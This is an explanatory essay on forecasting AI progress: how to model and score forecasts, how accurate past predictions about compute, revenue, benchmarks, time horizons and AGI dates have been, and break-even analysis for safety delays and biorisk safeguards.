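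Whether a law passes is the clearest case of separate outcomes, but its contents are less clear-cut. In the 2008 interview, Courtney said that there are usually only a few well-defined ways to regulate a market, and that politics tends to remove the extremes. But an AI bill can set a fine, or the computing threshold above which it applies, at almost any figure. The date a law takes effect can also fall anywhere within a range, and for American telephone companies in 1995 that date mattered as much as whether the law passed.

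Whether future computing capacity is a range or a set of separate outcomes depends on how many sites are involved. A company waiting for one very large data centre faces two outcomes, because the site will either have its electricity connection by December or not. Across hundreds of sites, total capacity can take almost any value, because individual delays largely average out as long as they are mostly unrelated. A ban on chip exports would affect every site in a country at once, so it should be treated as a separate outcome.

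For a company with a fixed rule about releases, whether a model crosses a danger threshold is a yes-or-no question, but the ability behind it is usually continuous. Suppose the limit is a score of 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the company's forecast for its next model is a normal curve centred on 45% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance of passing the limit is then about 16%, but the company should also keep the mean and standard deviation, since it may later move the limit. The question would be closer to a discrete one if success required a long chain of steps and a model that failed at any of them achieved nothing, because scores would then cluster near the top and bottom of the scale.

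Self-sustaining research means that AI systems improve AI enough for each round of progress to bring about another at least as large. Suppose that the first round yields one unit of progress and every later round yields $r$ times as much as the round before it. After $n$ rounds the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}$$

If $r$ is below 1, the total approaches a limit of $1/(1-r)$. If $r$ is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the calculation, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. There are therefore two kinds of long-run outcome, even though $r$ itself varies continuously. When $r$ is close to 1, the difference between them takes many rounds to show. After five rounds, an $r$ of 0.95 has produced 4.5 units and an $r$ of 1.05 has produced 5.5, but after fifty rounds the totals are about 18 and 209. A planner can treat the question as a range for the next few rounds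 but needs a separate branch for each outcome over the long run.

A range is a better starting point than separate outcomes for estimating the share of jobs lost to AI. The share could be anything up to 100%, or negative if AI leads employers to hire more people. Economists' rival causal models predict opposite effects, which is a reason to consider separate outcomes. But each model could be right about different trades, so the total could fall anywhere on that scale.

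### When a range hides separate regimes

A distribution can be wrong even when the quantity is plainly continuous. Take the time horizon of AI systems, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Suppose for illustration that it is 16 hours today, and that it will double either every four months or every seven. In two years there is room for six doublings at the faster rate and about 3.4 at the slower one:

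$$16 \times 2^{24/4} = 1{,}024 \text{ hours} \qquad\qquad 16 \times 2^{24/7} \approx 172 \text{ hours}$$

At forty hours a week, that is the difference between about six months of work and one month. If a forecaster thinks the two rates equally likely, the mean horizon is about 598 hours, which neither rate would produce. Averaging the two doubling times instead gives 5.5 months and a horizon of about 329 hours, and averaging the number of doublings gives about 420 hours, but neither rate would produce those horizons either.

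Planning for the mean can lead to a poor decision. Suppose an institute has to commission tasks now to test the models that will exist in two years. To measure a model's horizon, it needs tasks longer than that horizon, and longer tasks cost more. Tasks of just over 600 hours, based on the mean, would be too short if progress is fast. If progress is slow, 200-hour tasks would be enough. In either case, the institute would pay roughly three times as much as for the 200-hour tasks and gain nothing. Its sensible choices are about 200 hours or well over 1,000.

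The two outcomes can remain separate even if each rate is somewhat uncertain. If the fast doubling time is between 3.5 and 4.5 months and the slow one is between six and eight, the horizon will end up either between about 645 and 1,855 hours or between 128 and 256. The mean of 598 still falls in neither interval. But if the doubling time could be anything from four to seven months, 598 hours is possible and corresponds to a doubling time of about 4.6 months. Two different estimates of the same trend are therefore not enough to treat the outcomes as separate. The forecaster needs a reason to believe in two regimes, such as a funding boom that will either continue or collapse.

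If there is such a reason, the forecaster can build a tree with two branches and put a distribution on each. Courtney and his co-authors gave similar advice in 1997. They recommended a separate financial model for each outcome in which the industry would work differently, since changing a few inputs to a single model would miss the difference. They also advised companies to work out the path to each outcome and watch for signs of which one they were on. In the example, the horizon after eight months would be 64 hours on the fast path and about 35 on the slow one. The institute could begin with the 200-hour tasks and commission longer ones if the eight-month measurement was near 64 hours, provided it was accurate enough to tell the two paths apart.

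### What is lost in a yes-or-no question

People often do the reverse and split a range into two outcomes. A government might ask its advisers whether AI will eliminate more than 5% of jobs within a given period. One adviser thinks losses will fall between 4% and 6%, with every value equally likely. Another thinks losses will be either 1% or 30%, with equal probability. Both would answer "50%", even though only the second thinks losses could reach 30%.

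If each percentage point costs $10 billion in benefits, the first adviser expects a bill of $50 billion and rules out more than $60 billion. The second expects $155 billion on average, with an even chance of $300 billion. Their two answers don't show this disagreement. Asking about a threshold of 10% would reveal it, because the first adviser would answer 0% and the second would still answer 50%.

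Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, argued that most real exposures vary in size and that yes-or-no bets capture them poorly. Tetlock, a psychologist who had studied political experts' forecasts for decades, later disagreed with Taleb about how much this counts against forecasting tournaments. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argued that a good record on yes-or-no questions does not guarantee good results when payoffs vary, and under some distributions probably indicates the opposite. The difference between yes-or-no forecasts and payoffs is greatest for fat-tailed quantities, where a few extreme values account for much of the total. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, added that expert judgement fails to reflect the risk of extremes,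 and that tournaments are incompatible with the statistical methods for assessing it.

Defenders reply that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to geopolitical questions, not to measure extremes. That is a fair defence, but it does not help a government that has to budget for job losses. Taleb's objection is much weaker for a question such as whether a particular law will pass, because the yes-or-no outcome is most of what people want to know.

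Medical researchers have long disagreed about whether to divide continuous measurements into categories. *Prognostic study of continuous variables*, a study of childhood leukaemia, points out that when patients are sorted by a cut-off in, for example, their white blood cell count, two patients just either side of it are treated as less alike than two at opposite ends of the same category. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* adds that using only two categories loses the most information, and that results can change with the choice of cut-off. Tustumi (2022), in *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables*, defends cut-offs because they make it easier for doctors to decide, for example, whether to operate. The REMARK guidance can reconcile these positions, because it says that categories may be necessary for a decision but are unnecessary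 for the statistical analysis. Analysts can therefore keep the measurement continuous until someone has to act on it.

An AI company that ignores this could miss a danger as it approaches. Suppose that four successive models score 5%, 20%, 35% and 49% on a test with a limit of 50%. If the company records only whether each model exceeded the limit, it has four identical results and no reason to expect the fifth to differ. If it records the scores, it can see that the next model will probably exceed the limit, and could start work on safeguards early.

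### How to score each type

For separate outcomes, the standard measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, the score is

$$(p - y)^2$$

and lower is better. A forecaster who gives a law a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

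The squaring matters. Suppose the forecaster privately believes that the chance is $q$. Her expected score is then

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$, so she does best by stating what she believes. If the score were simply the distance between $p$ and $y$, a forecaster who believed 70% would get the best expected score by claiming 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if an honest forecast is the only one with the best expected score.

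For a range, forecasters can use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the field, also lists as strictly proper. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) gives it in a form that is easy to calculate:

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - \tilde{X}|$$

Here $y$ is the actual value, and $X$ and $\tilde{X}$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the forecast's average distance from the actual value. The second is half the average distance between the two draws, and subtracting it reduces the penalty for expressing uncertainty. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the distance between that number and the actual value.

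Applied to the time horizon in two years, the CRPS gives these scores in hours for three forecasts:

| Forecast | If the outcome is 172 or 1,024 | If the outcome is 598 |
|---|---|---|
| 598 hours exactly | 426 | 0 |
| Every value from 172 to 1,024 equally likely | 284 | 71 |
| Half on 172, half on 1,024 | 213 | 213 |

If there are two regimes, the forecaster who recognised them gets half the error of the one who gave the mean, and also does better than the one who spread the probability smoothly. The smooth forecast can do much better if there are not two regimes. The bottom row also shows a weakness in the CRPS. A forecaster who ruled out 598 hours gets the same score when the outcome is 598 hours as when it is one of the two predicted values. A single score therefore cannot show whether the regimes were real. That requires checking, over many forecasts, whether outcomes keep falling between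 the predicted values.

As *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) explains, the CRPS equals the Brier score for the question "Will the value be at or below this threshold?", added up over every possible threshold. In the bottom row of the table, for example, the two-regime forecast gives a probability of 50% at each threshold between 172 and 1,024 hours, so its Brier score at each is 0.25. Over the 852 hours in that range, this adds up to 213.

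A decision-maker who cares about only one threshold can calculate the Brier score at that threshold and ignore the rest of the range. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) describes this for forecasts of peak wind speeds, and warns that scores at very high thresholds rest on relatively little data. Forecasts of AI disasters have the same problem. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance each year to an event that has never happened will score 0.0001 in every year without the event, and one who gives 0.1% will score 0.000001. Both scores look excellent, although one forecaster thinks the event ten times as likely as the other does, and it could take decades of scores to show which was closer to the truth.

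## How predictable are questions about AI?

Several groups have scored forecasts about AI against what later happened, mostly over one to three years. The forecasters did reasonably well on test scores that were already rising, and much worse on revenue and new abilities. Nobody has a track record yet in predicting when general AI will arrive, because it has not arrived by any agreed definition.

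### Computing power and money

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters, who earned that name through outstanding results in earlier forecasting tournaments. In late 2025 the panel forecast the capacity of the world's largest data centres, which stood at 36 gigawatts in 2024. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 and the median superforecaster 86, both within the International Energy Agency's projection of 62 to 108. The agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't test the forecasts' accuracy, since everyone can read the same construction plans. Even for something as visible as data centre construction, the top of the agency's range is 1.7 times the bottom.

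Small differences in a growth rate also compound. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that the computing used to train the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year. After three years, that range becomes 64 to 125 times as much computing. A forecaster who is right about the trend can therefore still be wrong by a factor of about two, even without a shortage of electricity or a collapse in funding.

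Revenue is harder to predict. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, forecast the year's AI progress in an online survey. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by December. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

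A more ambitious revenue forecast looked too fast for a while. In a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue running at about $100 billion a year. A scorecard of the essay, *Situational Awareness* (2026), judged revenue to be well behind that, using spring reports of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic. In August 2026, Reuters put Anthropic alone above $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). In September 2026, Axios gave a similar figure for OpenAI (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but if they are roughly right, the scorecard's verdict was doubtful by autumn.

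### Why loss is predictable and a given ability is not

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The loss measures how badly it does this. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

As companies use more computing power $C$, with model size and data to match, the loss falls along a smooth curve of roughly this form:

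$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no amount of computing would remove. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. A company can train a series of small models, use them to estimate $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$, and then predict the approximate loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Sarma and colleagues describe these laws as remarkably consistent within the current approach to AI.

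Loss is predictable largely because it averages over an enormous number of tokens, but this averaging also makes it a poor guide to any one ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on knowing some dangerous technique. If a larger model raises the probability of the right token from 5% to 90%, its loss on those tokens falls from about 3.0 to 0.1. This lowers its average loss by only 0.0003, which is too little to notice.

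Many abilities are also all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attack that fails at the last step achieves nothing. Suppose a task has 30 steps, a model must get every one right, and its errors are independent:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 98% | 55% |
| 99% | 74% |

The left-hand column can improve steadily over several models while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparently sudden abilities come from this kind of scoring. When they scored the probability of the right answer instead of marking answers right or wrong, the jumps became smooth, predictable improvement.

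This is more useful to a researcher studying how models learn than to a company deciding whether to release one. The company needs to know whether the model can finish the job, which the right-hand column shows. If a forecaster predicts 95% success per step and the true rate is 98%, that small error lowers the forecast for the whole task from 55% to 21%. The calculation is different if the model can notice mistakes and try again. The formula for loss also leaves out the tools, instructions and further training that a company adds later.

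One recent extrapolation of a single AI ability proved too low within months. Researchers measured how long a task, in human working time, models could complete without first writing out their reasoning. Based on models released from 2019 to April 2026, their median prediction was that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then put an OpenAI model of September 2026 at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough, and anything from eight minutes to an hour is possible, but even eight minutes is more than the seven predicted for 2028. The researchers extrapolated over time, not computing power, so the result doesn't test scaling laws directly, but it does test the method most planners would use.

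Experts can also disagree by a decade about when AI will gain an ability. The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. The institute has since concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best systems are probably level with superforecasters on its own test. The margins of error overlap and more questions have yet to resolve, but Cowen's guess already looks much closer.

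### Forecasts of test scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes.

Almost all the forecasters underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They had predicted AI's results on three tests (mathematics, general knowledge and reading) and whether it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The Olympiad result was the most surprising. Superforecasters had given it a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%.

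The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So a general distrust of new technology can't explain the errors on AI.

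Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals did not beat a simple rule of extending the current trend. The groups' median forecasts were much better than the typical individual's, but did not clearly beat the rule either. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

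The 421 forecasters of 2025 did better on AI tests:

| Test | Score when they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (breaking into computer systems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
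| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The survey respondents were forecasting only one year ahead, which is easier than the two or three years of the 2022 tournament. OpenAI also announced much higher scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified around the time of the survey, so some respondents had newer information than the table suggests. They were also enthusiasts, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Such a group will look well informed in a year when AI progresses quickly. Within the group, though, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

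The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel shows that a one-year forecast can still fail badly. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030, although the set had only fifteen problems, so one or two lucky answers would have made a large difference.

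### The time-horizon trend

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizons using tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours. It fits a curve to a model's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, either 50% or 80%. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but estimates of its doubling time depend on the tasks and the starting year. All the doubling times in this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. The last column shows what each implies for the following year.

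| Models included | Doubling time | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, new tasks | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

The change from 165 to 131 days came from re-estimating existing models on new tasks, not from adding new models. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the later GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. The difference between 131 and 89 days comes from where the line starts, and there is no neutral way to choose the starting point. A line fitted to a shorter period shows a real acceleration sooner, but a few unusual models can distort it more easily.

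The trend strongly suggests that horizons will be longer next year, but it is a weak guide to how much longer. People have tended to guess too low. In April 2026 the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the panel's experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

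### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive have moved much earlier since 2020. On Metaculus, a website where many people post and revise predictions, the median date was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

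The movement in the dates suggests that the earlier forecasters were slow to take in the evidence, though it doesn't prove that the newer dates are more accurate. If the forecasters had weighed the evidence well, their later revisions should have gone in both directions. However, one large surprise that affected everybody's forecasts, such as the progress of language models after 2020, could have produced the same pattern even if everyone had reasoned well.

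Some forecasters have moved their AI timelines later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. In late 2025, the *AI 2027* scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

*AI 2027* made detailed predictions for each stage, so AI Futures Project could later check how far behind schedule the world was. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the expected pace. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70–90% by August 2026, depending on which measures were included. At 75%, the world takes sixteen months to cover what the scenario covers in twelve. The forecast was too fast, but far closer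 than most forecasts made in 2022. However, the group was grading its own work and dropped some old predictions from the comparison between the two rounds, so the apparent speeding up may be partly due to the change in sample.

The same update contains a simple model for dating an automated coder. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If uplift is $u$ today, $u - 1$ doubles every $T$ months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of $U$, then the number of months left is

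$$T \log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, which would be reached in about 21 months. He treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift, and using it gives about 44 months. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4, and a corrected trend from their surveys implies doubling every three and a half months, which together give about nine months. With the same formula and target, the date therefore ranges from mid-2027 to spring 2030. Much of the disagreement is about how useful AI is to programmers now, which somebody could in principle measure.

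### RAND's ratings

Sarma and colleagues rated six signals that people use to judge how fast AGI is approaching.

| Signal | Robustness | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Ability takes more than computing |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can all be wrong at once |
| AGI dates moving earlier | High | Definitions differ, and participants may be biased |
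| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New designs, training methods or tests could break them |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | Nobody has a track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date |
| Economic forecasts | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The top two signals rate highly because they concern chips, buildings and spending, which people can count. The bottom two depend on untested assumptions. The robustness ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. Even perfectly steady growth in computing power may be little help in predicting when a machine will do a lawyer's job.

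The third rating seems too generous. It rests on surveys, prediction markets and mathematical models moving in the same direction. These sources are not very independent, since they respond to the same new AI models and published trends. The review itself warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors.

Language models drafted most of the review's text. The RAND researchers supplied outlines and direction, checked every citation, and corrected errors, including references to nonexistent papers. They report no sign that the errors were biased in one direction, though they note that different models could share blind spots. The ratings also reflect the researchers' judgement, so the use of language models for drafting is no reason to dismiss them.

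Later results have made the review's benchmark figures out of date. It cites a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), which uses METR's data file, lists about twelve hours for the model Anthropic released in February 2026. The review also describes the best systems as well below expert level on FrontierMath, but *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of that test's hardest problems. These changes affect the review's account of where AI stands far more than its ratings, which don't depend on any particular score.

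### Economic effects and politics

Forecasting AI's effect on the economy requires predicting what AI will be able to do, how quickly employers will adopt it, and how they will reorganise work around it. Past technologies give little help in predicting how quickly AI will be adopted. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show large gains in productivity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a website is a much smaller step than redesigning a factory.

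People find it hard to tell even how AI affects their own work. In a METR trial reported in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Newer estimates of the effect are positive but vary widely, as the uplift figures do.

Economic forecasters looking far ahead often assume that the latest value will last. In 2023, 15% of new hires at the largest technology companies had no more than a year's experience. By late 2025 the share was about 7%. The panel's median forecast for 2040 was 7.8%. That may turn out to be right, but a share that roughly halved in two years is unlikely to barely change over the next fifteen.

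*Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) gives general reasons why social forecasts are less accurate than those in physics. Researchers seldom have a well-established theory of what causes what. They also have plenty of data, but little of it measures the thing they want to predict. For instance, forecasters of GDP have daily share prices but no daily record of what people spend.

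Decisions made by a few people are even harder to predict. *AI 2027* expected the best Chinese models to be about six months behind the best American ones in mid-2026, and its authors think this was basically right. But it also expected the Chinese government to have merged the country's AI projects by then, and there was no sign of that. The authors think their largest error was about public attention to AI, although they suspect they chose a poor measure of it. The 421 forecasters made a similar mistake. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

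Sometimes a company's decision makes a forecasting question impossible to resolve. Those forecasters also gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how persuasive its models were from "medium" to "high". In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework, so nobody could tell who had been right.

### Five years and more

There is little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts this long, and it is discouraging. In his study of political and economic experts, Tetlock found that most were no more accurate than well-informed amateurs or simple extrapolation. They were also slower to change their minds. For AI, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level machines would arrive. They could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from old predictions that had already failed. Forecasters often placed the event 15 to 25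 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction.

The results of the 2022 tournament don't support trusting people on long-range forecasts because they are good at short-range ones. Participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. Skill might still carry over to periods of five to eight years, but the institute cannot test that until its next group of questions resolves in 2030. One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

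Averaging experts' answers can hide how little they agree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040. But a quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less.

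### Disputed definitions

Unlike rain, AGI has no definition that forecasters agree on, and the choice of definition can affect a forecast more than any evidence. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap is far larger than the 13 years by which the 2047 date had moved since the previous survey.

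Even careful writers can define terms inconsistently. The RAND review's summary defines "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that outperform people at every task, but a later chapter defines it as machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a precise definition of AGI. A commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert gives 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. But the question is when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so respondents must predict the other panellists' opinions as well as the technology. The institute corrected an earlier report, discussed in *Introducing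 LEAP*, after a reader showed that it had misdescribed a similarly framed question.

### Measures that saturate

A test saturates when the best systems score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. GPT-3 scored about 43% on the general-knowledge test MMLU in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts, and many later models have scored in the high eighties. Next year's best MMLU score is now easy to predict, but the prediction is almost useless because the test has saturated.

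Saturation affects open-ended measures too. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, it was 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6. The upper bound rose from about four times the lower bound to more than eleven times, because METR's task set contains too few long tasks to show where the model starts to fail. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June 2026 it gave more than one value for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said they were not robust. Nobody could use these tasks to score a forecast that the horizon will reach 100 hours by a certain date, even if the forecast is sensible.

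Flaws in a test can also make a good forecast look bad. The 2025 forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI found slightly puzzling. OpenAI later audited 138 of the test's 500 problems, mostly ones that models kept failing. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. The forecasters may have judged the models' abilities correctly but not accounted for the faulty checks.

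### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some forecasts change the outcome they predict. Makridakis and colleagues contrast an astronomer, whose forecast does not affect a comet's path, with a central bank that forecasts a rise in house prices and then raises interest rates to restrain it. Suppose prices would rise by 8% if the bank did nothing, and its response takes off half a percentage point for every point it forecasts. A forecast of 8% then leads to a rise of 4%, so the forecast scores badly for accuracy even though it was useful. Only a forecast of about 5.3% would come true.

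A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was growing exponentially, and the industry turned his observation into a target. Moore described it as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up.

A prediction of rapid AI progress may attract the money that makes it come true, or alarm a government into slowing development. *AI 2027* did not make clear which of these effects its forecasts allowed for. Its published notes implied an adjustment for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its authors were assuming that none would happen. Its authors now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer, but if governments or companies do slow development, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

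The table gives a rough judgement of how far ahead a forecast of each kind is still worth using.

| Type of question | Usable span | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Two to five years | Shortages, export bans or a loss of funding |
| Training loss | The next one or two generations of models | A change in design or training method |
| Scores on an existing test | About a year | Saturation and faulty problems |
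| Time horizon | About a year, to within a factor of five | Choice of tasks and starting year |
| A specific new ability | Months | All-or-nothing tasks, and tools added after training |
| AI companies' revenue | Less than a year | Sudden changes in the growth rate |
| Economic effects | A year or two, where good data exist | Unknown speed of adoption |
| Political events | Months, for precise questions | Decisions by a few people |
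| Date of general AI | None shown so far | Disputed definitions and no track record |

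## When are forecasts and decision analysis enough?

Even a vague forecast is enough when every plausible value leads to the same choice. To check this, a decision-maker can find the value at which the best choice changes and see whether the plausible forecasts all fall on one side of it.

### The break-even probability

Suppose an AI company could delay a model's release to strengthen its safeguards. Let $p$ be the chance that releasing now causes serious harm, $L$ the loss if it does, $r$ the share of that harm the delay would prevent, and $C$ the cost of the delay. The company should delay if

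$$p \, r \, L > C \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. If the delay would cost $200 million and prevent half of a $20 billion loss, the break-even probability is 2%. If the company's advisers give estimates from 0.5% to 10%, those above 2% favor delaying and those below 2% favor releasing.

If the same safeguards took less time and the delay cost only $20 million, the break-even would fall to 0.2%, below every adviser's estimate. The advisers would still disagree by a factor of twenty, but the company would no longer have to find out who is right. It is therefore worth calculating the break-even before paying for a better forecast.

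Estimates that cluster around the break-even are less of a problem than they look. If the true chance is 1.9% and the company delays at a cost of $200 million, it loses only $10 million more on average than if it had released. A wide range of estimates is worse, because the company could release when the true chance is 10%, which costs an expected $800 million more than delaying.

The forecast of $r$ matters as much as the forecast of $p$, though people argue about it less. If the $20 million delay prevented only a tenth of the harm, the break-even probability would rise to 1%, and the adviser who said 0.5% would oppose the delay.

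Researchers have collected forecasts of some biological risks. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, two measures together would bring the risk back close to the baseline. The first is keeping the most advanced models' weights private and protecting the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round their safeguards. The second is requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen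 their customers and orders.

If these measures removed the whole increase, $r$ would be 0.8. American agencies value a life at about $10 million (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*), so 100,000 deaths would be a loss of $1 trillion. The measures would then prevent an expected loss of $12 billion a year. Even if the experts overstated the increase tenfold, the figure would be $1.2 billion, so a government could adopt a package that cost a few hundred million dollars without much faith in the forecast. Screening DNA orders might cost that little. The cost of keeping model weights private is much harder to estimate, because many researchers and companies would lose models they can now run and modify themselves.

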